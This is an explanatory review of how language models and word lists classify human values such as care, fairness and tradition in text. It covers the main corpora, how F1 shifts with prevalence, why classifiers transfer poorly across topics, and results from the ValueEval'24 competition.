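# Classifying human values in text with language models, and how far performance depends on context

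## What value detection is and how it is scored

Value detection is the task of deciding which human values, such as security, fairness or tradition, a piece of text expresses. The text can be a tweet, one sentence of a newspaper article or a whole argument, and the values come from a fixed list that psychologists drew up. Social scientists use the labels to study collections too large to read in full, for example to find out how newspapers frame immigration, which values party manifestos appeal to, or whether moral language on Twitter precedes violent protest. Early tools counted words from hand-made lists. Many newer ones are language models, which are neural networks that learn patterns of language from very large amounts of text.

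*Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values* (Liscio, Dondera and colleagues, 2022) defines the task formally. Given a list of n values, a classifier maps each text to (y₁, …, yₙ), where yᵢ is 1 if the text expresses value i and 0 otherwise. A text may express several values or none, so this is a multi-label problem.

A writer can express a value by complaining that it is missing. A sentence praising nurses and a sentence about patients left to die both concern care. Some corpora label the two cases separately. In ValuesML, a collection of news articles and manifestos, annotators marked whether a sentence presents a value as attained or as constrained. Classifier studies often discard this distinction. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, count a value as expressed if either mark is present, and Nguyen, Chen and colleagues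 (2023), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, merge the virtue and the vice of each moral category. A positive label in these studies therefore shows that a text concerns a value, but not whether the text presents that value as fulfilled or lacking.

### Neighbouring tasks

Value detection identifies which values a text expresses, whereas sentiment analysis classifies its feeling as positive or negative. Two tweets can be equally negative even though one objects to cruelty and the other to disrespect for the police. Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues (2020) write in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* that detecting moral categories is harder than ordinary sentiment analysis because the categories occur together, writers often only hint at them, and the right answer is partly a matter of judgment.

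Value detection also differs from measuring what a writer personally cares about, because its labels describe the text and only indirectly the person. Psychologists usually measure personal values with questionnaires. Text is weaker evidence, since people can display values they do not hold. The coding guide by Hoover and colleagues includes the example "Everything that is going on with abortion these days is reprehensible." This complaint is probably about women's rights, and so about fairness, if the writer is a secular liberal, but it may be about purity if the writer is a conservative Christian. Hoover and colleagues instruct annotators to rely mainly on explicit signals and to guess at the writer's intent only where they can defend the guess.

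A separate line of research studies which values a language model itself holds or favours. Yeste and Rosso distinguish this from value detection, since a model that correctly identifies tradition in a manifesto does not thereby show that it prefers tradition. The two overlap when someone runs a value detector on a chatbot's answers, though the detector still classifies those answers as it would any other text.

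### The two lists of values

Most of the work uses one of two lists. Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out in 2004, traces moral judgments back to a handful of intuitions. Each foundation pairs a virtue with a vice:

- care/harm: looking after others, and not hurting them;
- fairness/cheating: equal treatment, and not exploiting people;
- loyalty/betrayal: standing by one's own group;
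- authority/subversion: respect for authority and tradition;
- sanctity/degradation: keeping the body and sacred things from contamination. Many papers call this one purity.

Virtue and vice do not always appear together in language, so Hoover and colleagues had their annotators label each of the ten virtues and vices separately, with an eleventh label for nonmoral texts. For example, the annotators labeled the tweet "Which oppression is worse, sexism or racism?" (reprinted by Liscio and colleagues) as harm and cheating.

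Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values defines values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as "guiding principles in the life of a person or group." The original version has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. According to *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), Schwartz derived them from a questionnaire completed by 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. A refined version has 19 values, splitting some of the original ten (self-direction becomes freedom of thought and freedom of action) and adding others, such as humility. Both versions arrange the values in a circle, where neighbouring values have compatible motives and opposite values conflict, as stimulation does with security.

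*MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a labelled example from a corpus of arguments. Its conclusion is that women are better managers than men, and its premise is that women who run both a job and a home learn to prioritise their time. The annotators labelled it with the value "achievement".

Schwartz's values and the moral foundations overlap in places (both include something like tradition), but they cover different things. Hedonism and achievement are Schwartz values but not moral concerns, so a text about enjoying a holiday can express a Schwartz value and still count as nonmoral under the foundations. The lists are also not fully settled. The annotators of the main Reddit corpus split fairness into equality and proportionality (reward in line with merit), and some researchers now add liberty as a foundation.

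### Three ways of classifying

The oldest method is the word list. A program splits the text into words, looks each one up in a dictionary that links words to values, and adds one to a value's count at every match. Each occurrence of "deceive", for example, adds one to the count for loyalty. Dividing the counts by the length of the text keeps long texts from scoring high just because they are long. The original Moral Foundations Dictionary has nearly 600 words, and its successor, MFD 2.0, has more than 2,000.

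Hopp, Fisher and colleagues (2021), in *The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)*, gave each word a weight for each moral foundation instead of sorting words into lists. They assigned each online worker one foundation per news article and asked them to highlight the passages that reflected it. A word's weight for a foundation is the fraction of times that workers assigned that foundation highlighted the word when they saw it. In their illustration, workers assigned care/harm saw "kill" 500 times and highlighted it 400 times, which gives a weight of 0.8. A new document's score for a foundation is the average weight of its words that appear in the dictionary.

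Word lists are easy to inspect and need no training, but Nguyen and colleagues found several faults in the three dictionaries. The dictionaries overlap little, with 89.5% of the words in the eMFD appearing in neither of the other two. MFD 2.0 includes "deify" but not "deified". It also links "father" to authority and "mother" to care, so a family story can be scored as moral just because it mentions parents. Counting words also doesn't capture how the writer uses them. The coding guide of Hoover and colleagues gives the example of someone threatening to murder a dog because it is too cute, which any list that puts "murder" under harm will count.

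A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. Yeste and Rosso describe a typical one, built on DeBERTa, a fairly small language model. The model turns a sentence into a list of numbers that represents its content. A final layer converts these into one score per value, and a logistic function turns each score into a probability. The probabilities need not add up to 1, because a sentence may express several values. The program reports a value if its probability reaches a threshold.

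Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a penalty, the binary cross-entropy, which for each value is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is the human label, 1 or 0. The penalty is large when the model gives a low probability to a value that the annotators marked, or a high one to a value that they did not. Researchers call this step fine-tuning, since the model already knows the language and learns only the new task.

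A classifier that uses a threshold of 0.5 for every value may almost never report the rare ones. Yeste and Rosso therefore tried every threshold from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01 on validation sentences. For each value, they kept the threshold that found the most true cases while at least 40% of the reported cases were correct, and used it unchanged in the final test. A threshold chosen this way suits the mix of texts in the validation set and may work poorly on a different mix.

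Prompting a language model requires no training on labelled texts. The researcher sends a general model an instruction that names the values, usually with the sentence to classify and a required output format. Yeste and Rosso's prompt gives a one-line definition of each of the 19 values and asks for a machine-readable list of the names of those that apply. A script checks the names against the official list. If the reply is malformed or contains an invented value, the script records no values for that sentence, so formatting errors turn into missed values. The researcher can also include a few solved examples in the prompt.

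Chen and colleagues distinguish prompts that ask about all values at once from prompts that ask about one value at a time. They also show how to get a probability from a model that answers in text. The model answers 1 or 0 for each value, and before each answer it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Dividing the probability of "1" by the combined probability of "1" and "0" gives a score between 0 and 1, which a researcher can rank or compare with a threshold. Prompting and trained classifiers overlap, because a chat model fine-tuned on value labels is a trained classifier that takes a prompt.

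### The standard corpora

Every method needs human labels, if only to check the results. For moral foundations, the main labelled collections come from Twitter, Reddit and the news. For Schwartz values, *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2024) describes two related sets of arguments. There is also the ValuesML collection, which was used in a 2024 competition where systems had to identify which of the 19 values each sentence refers to (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2024, *Human Value Detection (ValueEval)*).

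| Corpus | Values | Source | Size | Labellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus | 5 foundations, 10 poles | Tweets on seven topics | 35,108 tweets | 13 trained students, at least 3 per tweet |
| Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus | Foundations, with fairness split in two | 12 forums on US politics, French politics and everyday life | 17,886 comments | 27 trained students, at least 3 per comment |
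| eMFD news corpus | 5 foundations | Online news, 2016–17 | 1,010 articles (34,262 sentences) | 854 crowdworkers recruited, 557 finished |
| Webis-ArgValues-22 | 54 fine-grained values, grouped into 20 | Arguments, mostly from the US | 5,270 arguments | Crowdworkers, at least 3 per argument |
| Touché23-ValueEval (extends the previous set) | Same | Arguments from six kinds of source | 9,324 arguments | 3 crowdworkers per argument |
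| ValuesML | 19 Schwartz values | News articles and manifestos in nine languages | 2,648 texts (74,231 sentences) | More than 70 people, each in their mother tongue |

Values are probably more common in the moral-foundations collections than in an ordinary feed, because none of the collections is an unfiltered sample of what people write. Moral language is rare even on heated topics, so Hoover and colleagues picked many of their tweets for similarity to typical moral words. Hopp and colleagues dropped every article that had no words from the original dictionary.

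The prevalence of a value, meaning the share of texts that express it, also depends on how researchers combine the annotators' votes. Hoover and colleagues accept a label if at least half of a tweet's annotators chose it. By that rule, purity and degradation together cover at most about 9% of the Twitter corpus. Nguyen and colleagues accept a label if a single annotator chose it, and their figure for nearly the same tweets is 22.3%. A classifier is "right" only in the sense that it matches the labels such a rule produces, called the reference labels. Annotators often disagree, so this standard is less firm than the word "right" suggests.

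### The scores

For a single value, a classifier can make two kinds of mistake: it can flag a text that does not express the value, or miss one that does. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really express the value. Recall is the share of the texts expressing the value that the classifier flags. A cautious classifier tends to have high precision and low recall, a trigger-happy one the reverse. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean,

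F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which stays low if either of the two is low.

Each of the ten or 19 values gets its own F1 score, and papers average these scores in different ways. Macro-F1 is the plain mean, so a value with 50 examples counts as much as one with 5,000. Micro-F1 usually pools all decisions before computing a single score, so frequent labels dominate it, though Liscio and colleagues define it as the mean of the separate scores weighted by class size. Macro-F1 and micro-F1 can differ widely. As a baseline, Liscio and colleagues scored a dummy classifier that labels every tweet nonmoral. On the hate-speech tweets of the Twitter corpus, nearly all of which are nonmoral, it gets a micro-F1 of 92.2 out of 100 and a macro-F1 of 8.7. Yeste and Rosso report macro-F1 so that gains on rare values are visible.

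AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well a classifier ranks texts, without using a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the value gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A classifier with a high AUC can still label texts badly if its threshold is poorly set. Computing AUC properly requires graded scores, which a prompted model doesn't provide if it returns only a list of value names.

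### Why F1 can fall when the classifier has not changed

Suppose a classifier finds 60% of the texts that express a value and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 1,000 texts with a prevalence of 20%, it flags 120 of the 200 texts that express the value and 40 of the other 800. Precision is 120/160, or 0.75, recall is 0.60, and F1 is 0.67.

On 1,000 texts from a domain where the prevalence is 2%, the same classifier flags 12 of the 20 true cases and 49 of the 980 others. Recall is still 0.60, but precision falls to 12/61, about 0.20, and F1 is 0.30. The classifier's error rates are the same as before, but precision falls because there are far fewer true cases and many more texts that it can wrongly flag.

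In general, with recall r, false-alarm rate f and prevalence π,

F1 = 2rπ / [(1 + r)π + f(1 − π)].

Shifts of this size occur in real data. In the Twitter corpus, Hoover and colleagues count degradation in 941 of 4,891 tweets about #MeToo (19%) and in 28 of 5,593 tweets about the Baltimore protests (0.5%). The hypothetical classifier above would have an F1 of 0.66 on the #MeToo tweets and 0.10 on the Baltimore ones.

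A low F1 on a rare value is also better than it looks, because the baseline is lower. Flagging every text gives an F1 of 0.33 at 20% prevalence but only 0.04 at 2%. The classifier's F1 of 0.67 in the first domain is therefore about twice the baseline, while its 0.30 in the second is more than seven times the baseline. This is little help to someone who wants to use the labels in the second domain, since four out of five flags are still wrong.

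A drop in F1 from one domain to another can therefore come from a change in prevalence, a classifier that performs worse on the new wording, or both. Many papers report only F1, but recall and the false-alarm rate together separate the two causes. AUC also helps, because a change in prevalence alone does not affect it.

### What "context" means

When researchers say that value detection depends on context, they may mean any of four things by "context". One is the domain, the setting a body of text comes from, such as tweets about a hurricane, Reddit comments or newspaper articles. An in-domain test uses new texts from the training domain, while an out-of-domain test uses texts from a domain not used in training.

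Context can also mean the text around a sentence. The texts in ValuesML are 400 to 800 words long, according to *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), Touché's task page for the competition, but many classifiers receive one sentence at a time. Yeste and Rosso tried adding up to two previous sentences. The news corpus has the same mismatch. Hopp and colleagues' workers highlighted passages while reading whole articles, but Nguyen and colleagues later cut those articles into single sentences for training. The classifier therefore sees less context than the people whose labels it has to reproduce.

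Context can also mean culture and language. About 95% of the arguments in Webis-ArgValues-22 come from the United States, and a classifier trained on them may do worse on arguments from India or China. Translation adds a complication, because the English version of ValuesML, which Yeste and Rosso use, replaces the original sentences in other languages with machine translations.

The last sense of context is the reader. Epstein and colleagues showed annotators the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" All of them found that it strongly expresses universal concern, one of the 19 Schwartz values, and that it does not express tradition. They disagreed about humility, because some took the post as a reminder to be modest about what one can know of other people, and others saw little of that in it. The words, domain and language were the same for everyone, yet a single reference label for humility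 would have counted some of these readers as wrong.

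## Why people word the same value differently in different settings

Values hold across situations, and according to Schwartz (2022) this separates them from norms and attitudes, which usually concern particular actions, objects or situations. Obedience and honesty, the examples given in the European Social Survey's (2023) chapter on human values, can each matter at work, at school, in sports or politics, and among family, friends or strangers. One might therefore expect a classifier that has learned to recognise honesty in one setting to recognise it in all of them.

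People usually express a value by mentioning whatever serves it in their setting, and seldom name the value itself. Liscio and colleagues (2022) give the example of safety, which concerns speed limits and seat belts in talk about driving, and distancing and face masks in talk about COVID-19. Everyday speech can be even more indirect. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* (Atari, Mehl and colleagues, 2023) uses recorded snippets of Americans' daily conversations. One of its examples of fairness is a speaker's remark that a man is in Virginia "serving time" for what he did. In its Facebook example of fairness, the writer longs for a world with "justice for all". A word list would probably detect fairness in the Facebook post but miss it in the remark about prison.

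### From values to local examples

Psychologists call the concrete act or situation that someone links to a value an "instantiation". *Value Instantiations* (Hanel, Correa Vione and colleagues, 2017) describes instantiations as connecting abstract values to specific actions. Recycling is an instantiation of protecting the environment, just as football is an instantiation of sport. Schwartz's claim that values hold across situations applies to the abstract goal, but a tweet or a news sentence mostly contains instantiations, so the wording can change completely while the goal stays the same.

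Ponizovskiy argues that a value is relevant to a behaviour only if the person sees that behaviour as a valid instance of the value. For example, someone who thinks of recycling as a household chore can write about it at length without expressing any concern for nature.

Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, gave 630 people, mostly students, in north-east Brazil, south-west India and south Wales four values each from a set of 23. Participants described situations in which each value mattered, who was there and what they did. Some answers closely reflected local conditions. Brazilians linked electric fences with family security, and Indians brought up caste in connection with equality. For protecting the environment, 62% of the Brazilians mentioned throwing rubbish in a bin, compared with 3% of the Indians. For creativity,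 57% of the British participants mentioned art, compared with 6% of the Indians.

Those were the only two gaps of 50 percentage points or more, mainly because people within each country also disagreed with each other. In India, no example appeared in even half of the answers for any value. The study could detect only large differences, because about 35 people per country answered for each value and many Indian participants wrote short answers in a second language. Still, the results suggest that personal experience shapes people's examples at least as much as nationality does.

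### Three changes that can defeat a classifier

Let x be a text and y the label for one value. P(x) describes how often each text appears in a setting, P(y) is the prevalence of the value, and P(y|x) is the probability that y is the right label for text x. A classifier estimates P(y|x) from its training texts. Any of the three can differ in a new setting.

A change in P(x) means that the texts use different words. Suppose a classifier has learned about safety from texts on driving and is then given a sentence about face masks. Readers would connect both seat belts and masks with safety, so the rule that links texts to values is the same, but the classifier has seen no examples about masks. Adding labelled texts, either about the pandemic or from a wide range of topics, can fix this. A language model may need fairly few of them, because its general training already included texts about masks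 and it can relate masks to other kinds of protection.

A change in P(y) means the value becomes more or less common. In the Twitter corpus, annotators labelled 11% of the tweets about the Baltimore protests as betrayal, compared with 0.9% of the All Lives Matter tweets. The gap between a labelled corpus and ordinary talk can be even larger. Annotators found at least one moral virtue or vice in 61% of the All Lives Matter tweets, while Atari and colleagues' annotators found one in only 3.9% of 50,961 snippets of recorded conversation.

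Correcting for this takes less work than retraining. If the prevalence was π in training and is π′ now, and if the texts that express the value (and those that do not) look the same as before, Bayes' rule converts the classifier's old probability p into

p′ = p(π′/π) / [p(π′/π) + (1 − p)(1 − π′)/(1 − π)].

For example, a classifier trained on the Baltimore tweets might give a tweet a 0.50 probability of betrayal. Among the All Lives Matter tweets, the same tweet should get about 0.07. A researcher can estimate π′ by labelling a random sample of the new texts, but a rare value needs a large sample, because at a rate of 0.9%, 500 tweets contain only four or five cases. Guessing π′ is risky because people can misjudge how often morality comes up. When Atari and colleagues asked people how many of their conversations touch on morality, the average estimate was 21.5%, but the figure from the recordings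 was 4.7%, even with general words like "wrong" and "good" included.

A change in P(y|x) means that the same words express a different value. Liscio and colleagues suggest that "taxes" may signal authority on a libertarian blog and community on a socialist one. Extra training data from libertarian blogs would only make a classifier more confident in the wrong answer about socialist ones. Mixing the two sources does not help either if the sentences are identical, because with equal numbers of each, the classifier can do no better than give each value a probability of one half. It needs labelled texts from the new setting and some indication of where a sentence comes from, such as the name of the blog or the preceding paragraph. Including that information in x makes the two inputs different and may remove the ambiguity. How often this problem arises therefore depends partly on how much context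 the input includes.

Real settings usually differ in several of these ways at once. P(y) is the average of P(y|x) over all the texts, so a different mix of texts will usually change the prevalence too.

A second experiment by Hanel and colleagues gives some idea of how often an example's meaning changes between countries. They showed students in Brazil and Britain 138 examples, most of them from the first study, and asked which of six values each one promoted. For 86 of the 137 examples that they could compare, the expected value was clearly the top choice in both countries. British participants had seldom thought of saving water as a way to protect the environment, but they easily matched it to that value.

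Only five examples differed by 50 points or more. Travelling meant pleasure to 84% of the Brazilians and freedom to 75% of the British. "Living your own life and not following the crowd" meant self-discipline to 84% of the Brazilians and freedom to 83% of the British, even though Schwartz's theory treats those two values as conflicting. People in these two countries therefore differ more in which examples they think of than in what they take the examples to mean, and more data can correct for that kind of difference. However, the test was lenient, because choosing from six values is easier than finding a value in free text, and the 50-point cut-off hides smaller differences.

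### Which words a classifier relies on

In *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?*, Liscio, Araque and colleagues (2023) used a method they call Tomea to look for such differences inside trained classifiers. The Twitter corpus has seven topics: All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests, the 2016 US election, #MeToo, Hurricane Sandy and a collection of hate speech. For each topic, they trained one classifier based on BERT, a small language model, first on the other six topics and then on the topic itself.

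They then used SHAP to measure how much each word pushes a classifier towards a label. SHAP compares the prediction with and without the word, for every combination of the other words in the tweet, and averages the differences. To use invented numbers, a classifier might put the probability of harm at 0.05 for an empty text, 0.10 for "police", 0.60 for "brutality" and 0.75 for "police brutality". Adding "brutality" raises the probability by 0.55 without "police" and by 0.65 with it, so its impact is the average, 0.60. The impact of "police" is 0.10, and the two impacts add up to the total rise of 0.70.

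Liscio and colleagues added up each word's impacts over all the tweets on a topic and merged inflected forms of the same word. This produced 70 lists of words, one for each of the ten virtues and vices in each topic. They converted the impacts to z-scores, which show how many standard deviations a word is above or below the average of its list.

To compare two topics on one virtue or vice, let a and b be a word's z-scores in the two lists, and let n be the number of words that the lists share. The distance is

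m = (1/n) √Σ(a − b)²,

with the sum running over the shared words. The overall distance between two topics combines all ten:

d = √(m₁² + m₂² + … + m₁₀²).

The formula leaves out any word that occurs in only one of the topics. If nobody mentions masks when discussing driving, "mask" adds nothing to the distance, although the safety example describes exactly this kind of difference. Dividing by n also makes topics that share many words look closer, even if the typical word differs just as much. Liscio and colleagues chose this deliberately to reward shared vocabulary, but as a result the distance combines how many words the topics share with how much those words differ.

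Some words signalled the same value across topics. "Equality" was a very strong cue for fairness, with an impact score of 21.9 in the All Lives Matter tweets and 27.7 in the Black Lives Matter tweets. "Protect" and "compassion" signalled care in the All Lives Matter and hurricane tweets, whereas "rescue" and "donation" were specific to the hurricane. Other cues differed widely between topics. "Treason" scored 24.6 for betrayal in the Black Lives Matter tweets but only 2.6 in the All Lives Matter tweets, even though these two topics are among the closest overall. For subversion, the influential words were "overthrow" and "mayhem" in the All Lives Matter tweets, and "defiance" and "encourage" in the Black Lives Matter tweets. Liscio and colleagues take this to mean that the All Lives Matter writers condemn subversion and the Black Lives Matter writers encourage it.

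A word's score can differ between two sets of tweets even if its meaning doesn't, because the impacts are sums over tweets and a word that people use often can build up a high total. Only 40 of the All Lives Matter tweets are labelled betrayal, compared with 169 of the Black Lives Matter tweets, so "treason" may score low in the first set because few people wrote it. The most striking example is "embarrassing", which scores −0.1 for degradation in the hurricane tweets and 27.2 in the Baltimore tweets, but only 28 Baltimore tweets are labelled degradation. "Looting" is better evidence of a change in P(y|x), because it points to harm in the All Lives Matter tweets and to cheating in the election tweets. But its scores are modest (3.5 and 6.4), and Liscio and colleagues picked their examples by hand.

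The hate-speech and Baltimore tweets were the furthest from the other topics. Distances, multiplied by 100, ranged from 4.62 between the election and the hurricane to 6.84 between hate speech and All Lives Matter. Scarce labels probably explain much of why hate speech and Baltimore stood out. On unseen tweets from their own topic, the hate-speech classifier reached a macro-F1 of only 8.7 out of 100 and the Baltimore classifier 32.1, while the other five scored between 53.9 and 85.3, and the words that a failing classifier relies on reveal little about how people write.

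To check the distances against human judgment, Liscio and colleagues showed 159 online workers the ten most influential words for the same virtue or vice in three topics and asked whether the first topic was more like the second or the third. Three workers made each of the 1,050 comparisons. The rank correlation between their answers and the distances was 0.40 overall, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation.

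The table shows this correlation for each virtue and vice, next to the average distance (again multiplied by 100) between the five topics with adequate classifiers.

| Virtue or vice | Average distance, five topics | Correlation with human judgment, all seven topics |
|---|---|---|
| Subversion | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Authority | 1.79 | 0.20 |
| Purity | 1.77 | −0.05 |
| Loyalty | 1.72 | 0.52 |
| Fairness | 1.71 | 0.74 |
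| Care | 1.65 | 0.34 |
| Degradation | 1.43 | 0.35 |
| Cheating | 1.39 | 0.23 |
| Harm | 1.14 | 0.57 |
| Betrayal | 1.05 | 0.63 |

The cues for subversion and authority varied most between topics, and those for harm and betrayal varied least. This seems plausible because what counts as subversion depends on who is in charge, while injuries are much the same everywhere. But the workers' judgments only weakly support the distances for authority and don't support those for purity. Some mismatch was unavoidable because the workers saw ten words, while the distances are based on thousands. The workers also never saw the tweets, so their judgments can help show whether the distances reflect visible differences between the lists, but not how well the lists reflect people's writing.

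### How much moral vocabulary people share

Moral vocabulary arguably varies rather little, but the best-known evidence suggests that it differs with political ideology. Graham, Haidt and Nosek argued in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009) that liberals rely mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw more evenly on all five moral foundations. When they counted moral words in sermons, liberal and conservative pastors differed as predicted on every foundation except loyalty.

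*Do liberals and conservatives use different moral languages?* (Frimer, 2019) repeated the comparison in two religious settings and extended it to politics, the media and organisations. On average, only 30% of the replications succeeded, and the effects were 38 times smaller than in the original study. In the pooled data, conservatives used slightly more purity words (r = 0.14) and authority words (r = 0.05) than liberals. They used slightly fewer loyalty words (r = −0.08), the reverse of the prediction, and about as many harm and fairness words. Ideology accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the use of purity words, which had the largest correlation.

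Other researchers do find differences. *Moral Discourse in the Twitterverse*, by Sterling and Jost, analysed tweets by US residents and members of Congress and found that liberals and conservatives used similar language about harm but very different language about loyalty and authority. Wang and Inbar suggest that such studies disagree because the results depend on which dictionary the researchers use, and because many studies cover a single issue, on which one side may happen to moralise more than the other.

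Frimer's result is good evidence that both sides use general moral words at similar rates, but weaker evidence that a classifier trained on one side's texts would work on the other's. A fixed dictionary leaves out most local examples, such as masks and seat belts, and a word count cannot detect a change in meaning. In a 2012 comment on the website for his book The Righteous Mind, Haidt wrote that left and right both talk about fairness, rights and liberty but "often mean different things". If one group uses "fair" to mean equal shares and the other uses it to mean rewards based on merit, their word counts can still be identical.

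Research on individual writers points to a similar mixture. *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language* (2021) matched 107,798 Facebook updates by 2,691 people with their answers to a questionnaire on moral foundations. The language of the updates explained up to 21% of the variation in how much people cared about purity but only 4% for fairness. People who care a great deal about fairness apparently write much like everyone else, as we would expect if people use the vocabulary of fairness regardless of how much they care about it. Each concern was also associated with its own patterns of emotional and social language, so a list of moral words would probably miss some of the cues.

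### From different words to lost accuracy

Liscio and colleagues also tested whether their distances between topics predict how well a classifier works on another topic. They ran each of the seven classifiers on the other six topics and found a correlation of −0.79 between distance and macro-F1, so classifiers tended to score higher on closer topics.

This correlation is less informative than it looks, because each classifier had trained on the other six topics, including the tweets it was later tested on, before it specialised in its own. The hurricane classifier, for instance, scored 88.0 on the Black Lives Matter tweets, more than the 85.3 that the Black Lives Matter classifier reached on unseen tweets from its own topic. The correlation therefore mostly reflects how much a classifier retains about a topic after further training on a different one. The two topics with few moral labels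 also strengthen the correlation considerably. Across the 20 pairings of the other five topics, the published figures give a correlation of only about −0.3, although for four of these five test topics, closer training topics still tended to give better scores.

A classifier can still label text correctly when the cues for a value differ between topics. A tweet that accuses someone of treason often contains other signs of betrayal, so a classifier that gives little weight to "treason" may still get the label right. But in a debate about taxation, a single ambiguous word could make a large share of the labels wrong. Analysing the wording can show which cues differ. To measure how much these differences reduce accuracy, researchers have to exclude a topic from training and count the errors on it, as they did in the 2022 transfer experiment on these seven topics.

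## Tests on text from the training source, with and without the surrounding document

A drop in accuracy on a new topic has to be compared with accuracy on text from the training source, where value detection is already hard. The main current benchmark for Schwartz values is ValueEval'24, the 2024 competition on the ValuesML corpus. Its training and test texts come from the same pool of news sites and party manifestos, and the same teams of annotators labelled both, yet the best system had a macro-F1 of only 0.39.

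### The ValuesML corpus

ValuesML contains 2,354 news articles from 2019 to 2023 and 294 excerpts from the manifestos of 70 parties. For each of seven EU languages, Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026, *ValuesML*) drew 32,500 articles at random from a European Commission news database, kept those on topics such as immigration, health and energy, and sampled about 600 of them. A team leader then chose up to 300 that looked "value-laden". This saved the annotators time, because many articles, such as reports on financial markets or sports results, express few values. An unfiltered newspaper therefore probably contains fewer values than this test, so a classifier's precision would be lower on such a newspaper.

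The annotators were researchers who study values. Usually two of them read each text, highlighted passages and assigned values to them, and a curator settled their frequent disagreements. Software then split the texts into sentences. In *Overview of Touché 2024*, Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues (2024) used about 60% of the sentences for training, 20% for validation and 20% for the final test, and kept all sentences from a text in the same set. A classifier therefore never trains on part of a test article, though it may train on another article about the same events.

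About half the sentences express no value, and only 6% express more than one. Each of the 19 values appears in 3% of sentences on average. The share of sentences with any value ranges from 30% in French to 86% in Hebrew. In *Hierocles of Alexandria at Touché*, Legkas, Christodoulou and colleagues (2024) attribute part of this gap to the language teams' annotation styles, and warn that similar sentences in different languages may have different labels.

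### Scores in the competition

Nine teams took part. Legkas and colleagues won with XLM-RoBERTa-xl, a multilingual model they fine-tuned on the original nine languages. The runner-up scored 0.35, also on the original languages. On the English translation, the winners' best runs reached 0.37, but no other team scored above 0.28. One team prompted GPT-4o with the value descriptions from the annotators' guide and scored 0.25, about the same as the organisers' baseline, a simple BERT classifier (0.24). Random guessing scored 0.06.

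The organisers' overall figures are not plain averages of the scores for the 19 values. The winning run's 19 scores average 0.36, the same as for that team's best runs on the translation. By this measure, the winners gained no advantage from working with the original languages.

The table shows how common each value is in the whole corpus and how well the winning run detected it.

| Value | Share of sentences | F1 of the winning run |
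|---|---|---|
| Universalism: nature | 2.1% | 0.63 |
| Conformity: rules | 6.1% | 0.51 |
| Power: resources | 5.0% | 0.49 |
| Security: societal | 8.6% | 0.49 |
| Universalism: concern | 4.8% | 0.47 |
| Tradition | 1.3% | 0.46 |
| Achievement | 6.3% | 0.45 |
| Power: dominance | 4.5% | 0.42 |
| Security: personal | 2.0% | 0.42 |
| Hedonism | 0.8% | 0.37 |
| Benevolence: caring | 2.2% | 0.34 |
| Benevolence: dependability | 1.9% | 0.33 |
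| Face (public image) | 1.8% | 0.31 |
| Stimulation | 2.6% | 0.30 |
| Self-direction: action | 3.5% | 0.27 |
| Universalism: tolerance | 1.0% | 0.27 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | 1.3% | 0.24 |
| Self-direction: thought | 1.2% | 0.15 |
| Humility | 0.2% | 0.00 |

Common values tend to score higher (the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.66), but there are exceptions. Protecting nature has the best score even though only one sentence in 50 expresses it, probably because such sentences nearly always mention the climate, pollution or wildlife. Tradition scores slightly higher than achievement, which is five times as common. Freedom of action is more common than nature or tradition but scores only 0.27, perhaps because people can invoke it on almost any subject.

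Humility is so rare that the runner-up team left it out of training and accepted a score of zero. Legkas and colleagues increased the penalty for missing rare values. In one run on the translation, this raised humility to 0.11 and freedom of thought to 0.19, but the overall score did not improve. GPT-4o, which was not trained on the corpus, scored 0.15 on humility, higher than any of the trained systems. A lack of examples is therefore part of the problem, but 0.15 is still very low.

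Some of the difficulty comes from the distinctions between labels. The annotation guide by Reitis-Münstermann, Schulze Brock and colleagues (2024), *Values in News and Political Manifestos*, separates several values by who benefits. Keeping oneself, family or friends safe is personal security, while keeping a country or a social group safe is societal security. Looking after a relative is benevolence, but looking after vulnerable people in general is universal concern. Sentences of all four kinds may contain "protect" or "help", and the beneficiary may be a "they" identified only in the previous sentence. Annotators must also ignore budgets and costs unless money is essential to the sentence's reasoning, so a classifier that associates money with power will often be wrong.

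Deciding whether a sentence presents a value as attained or constrained is much easier than finding the value. When given the correct value, the best systems scored 0.83 on this task, compared with 0.52 for random guessing. But the BERT baseline scored 0.81, so most of the room for improvement is in finding the values.

### Using Schwartz's theory to guide the classifier

Schwartz's theory groups the 19 values into broader, higher-order categories, such as growth and self-protection, or personal and social focus. Each category has more training examples than any single value in it, so a classifier might do better by recognising the category first. Yeste and Rosso compared a classifier that predicts the 19 values directly with one that first detects the categories and then rules out every value outside them. They also tried first removing sentences that seem to express no value.

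The classifiers learned the categories to some extent, with a macro-F1 of 0.58 for growth versus self-protection, the easiest pair. But using the predicted categories to block values did not reliably improve the detection of individual values, because if the first step misses a category, the second step cannot recover any of its values.

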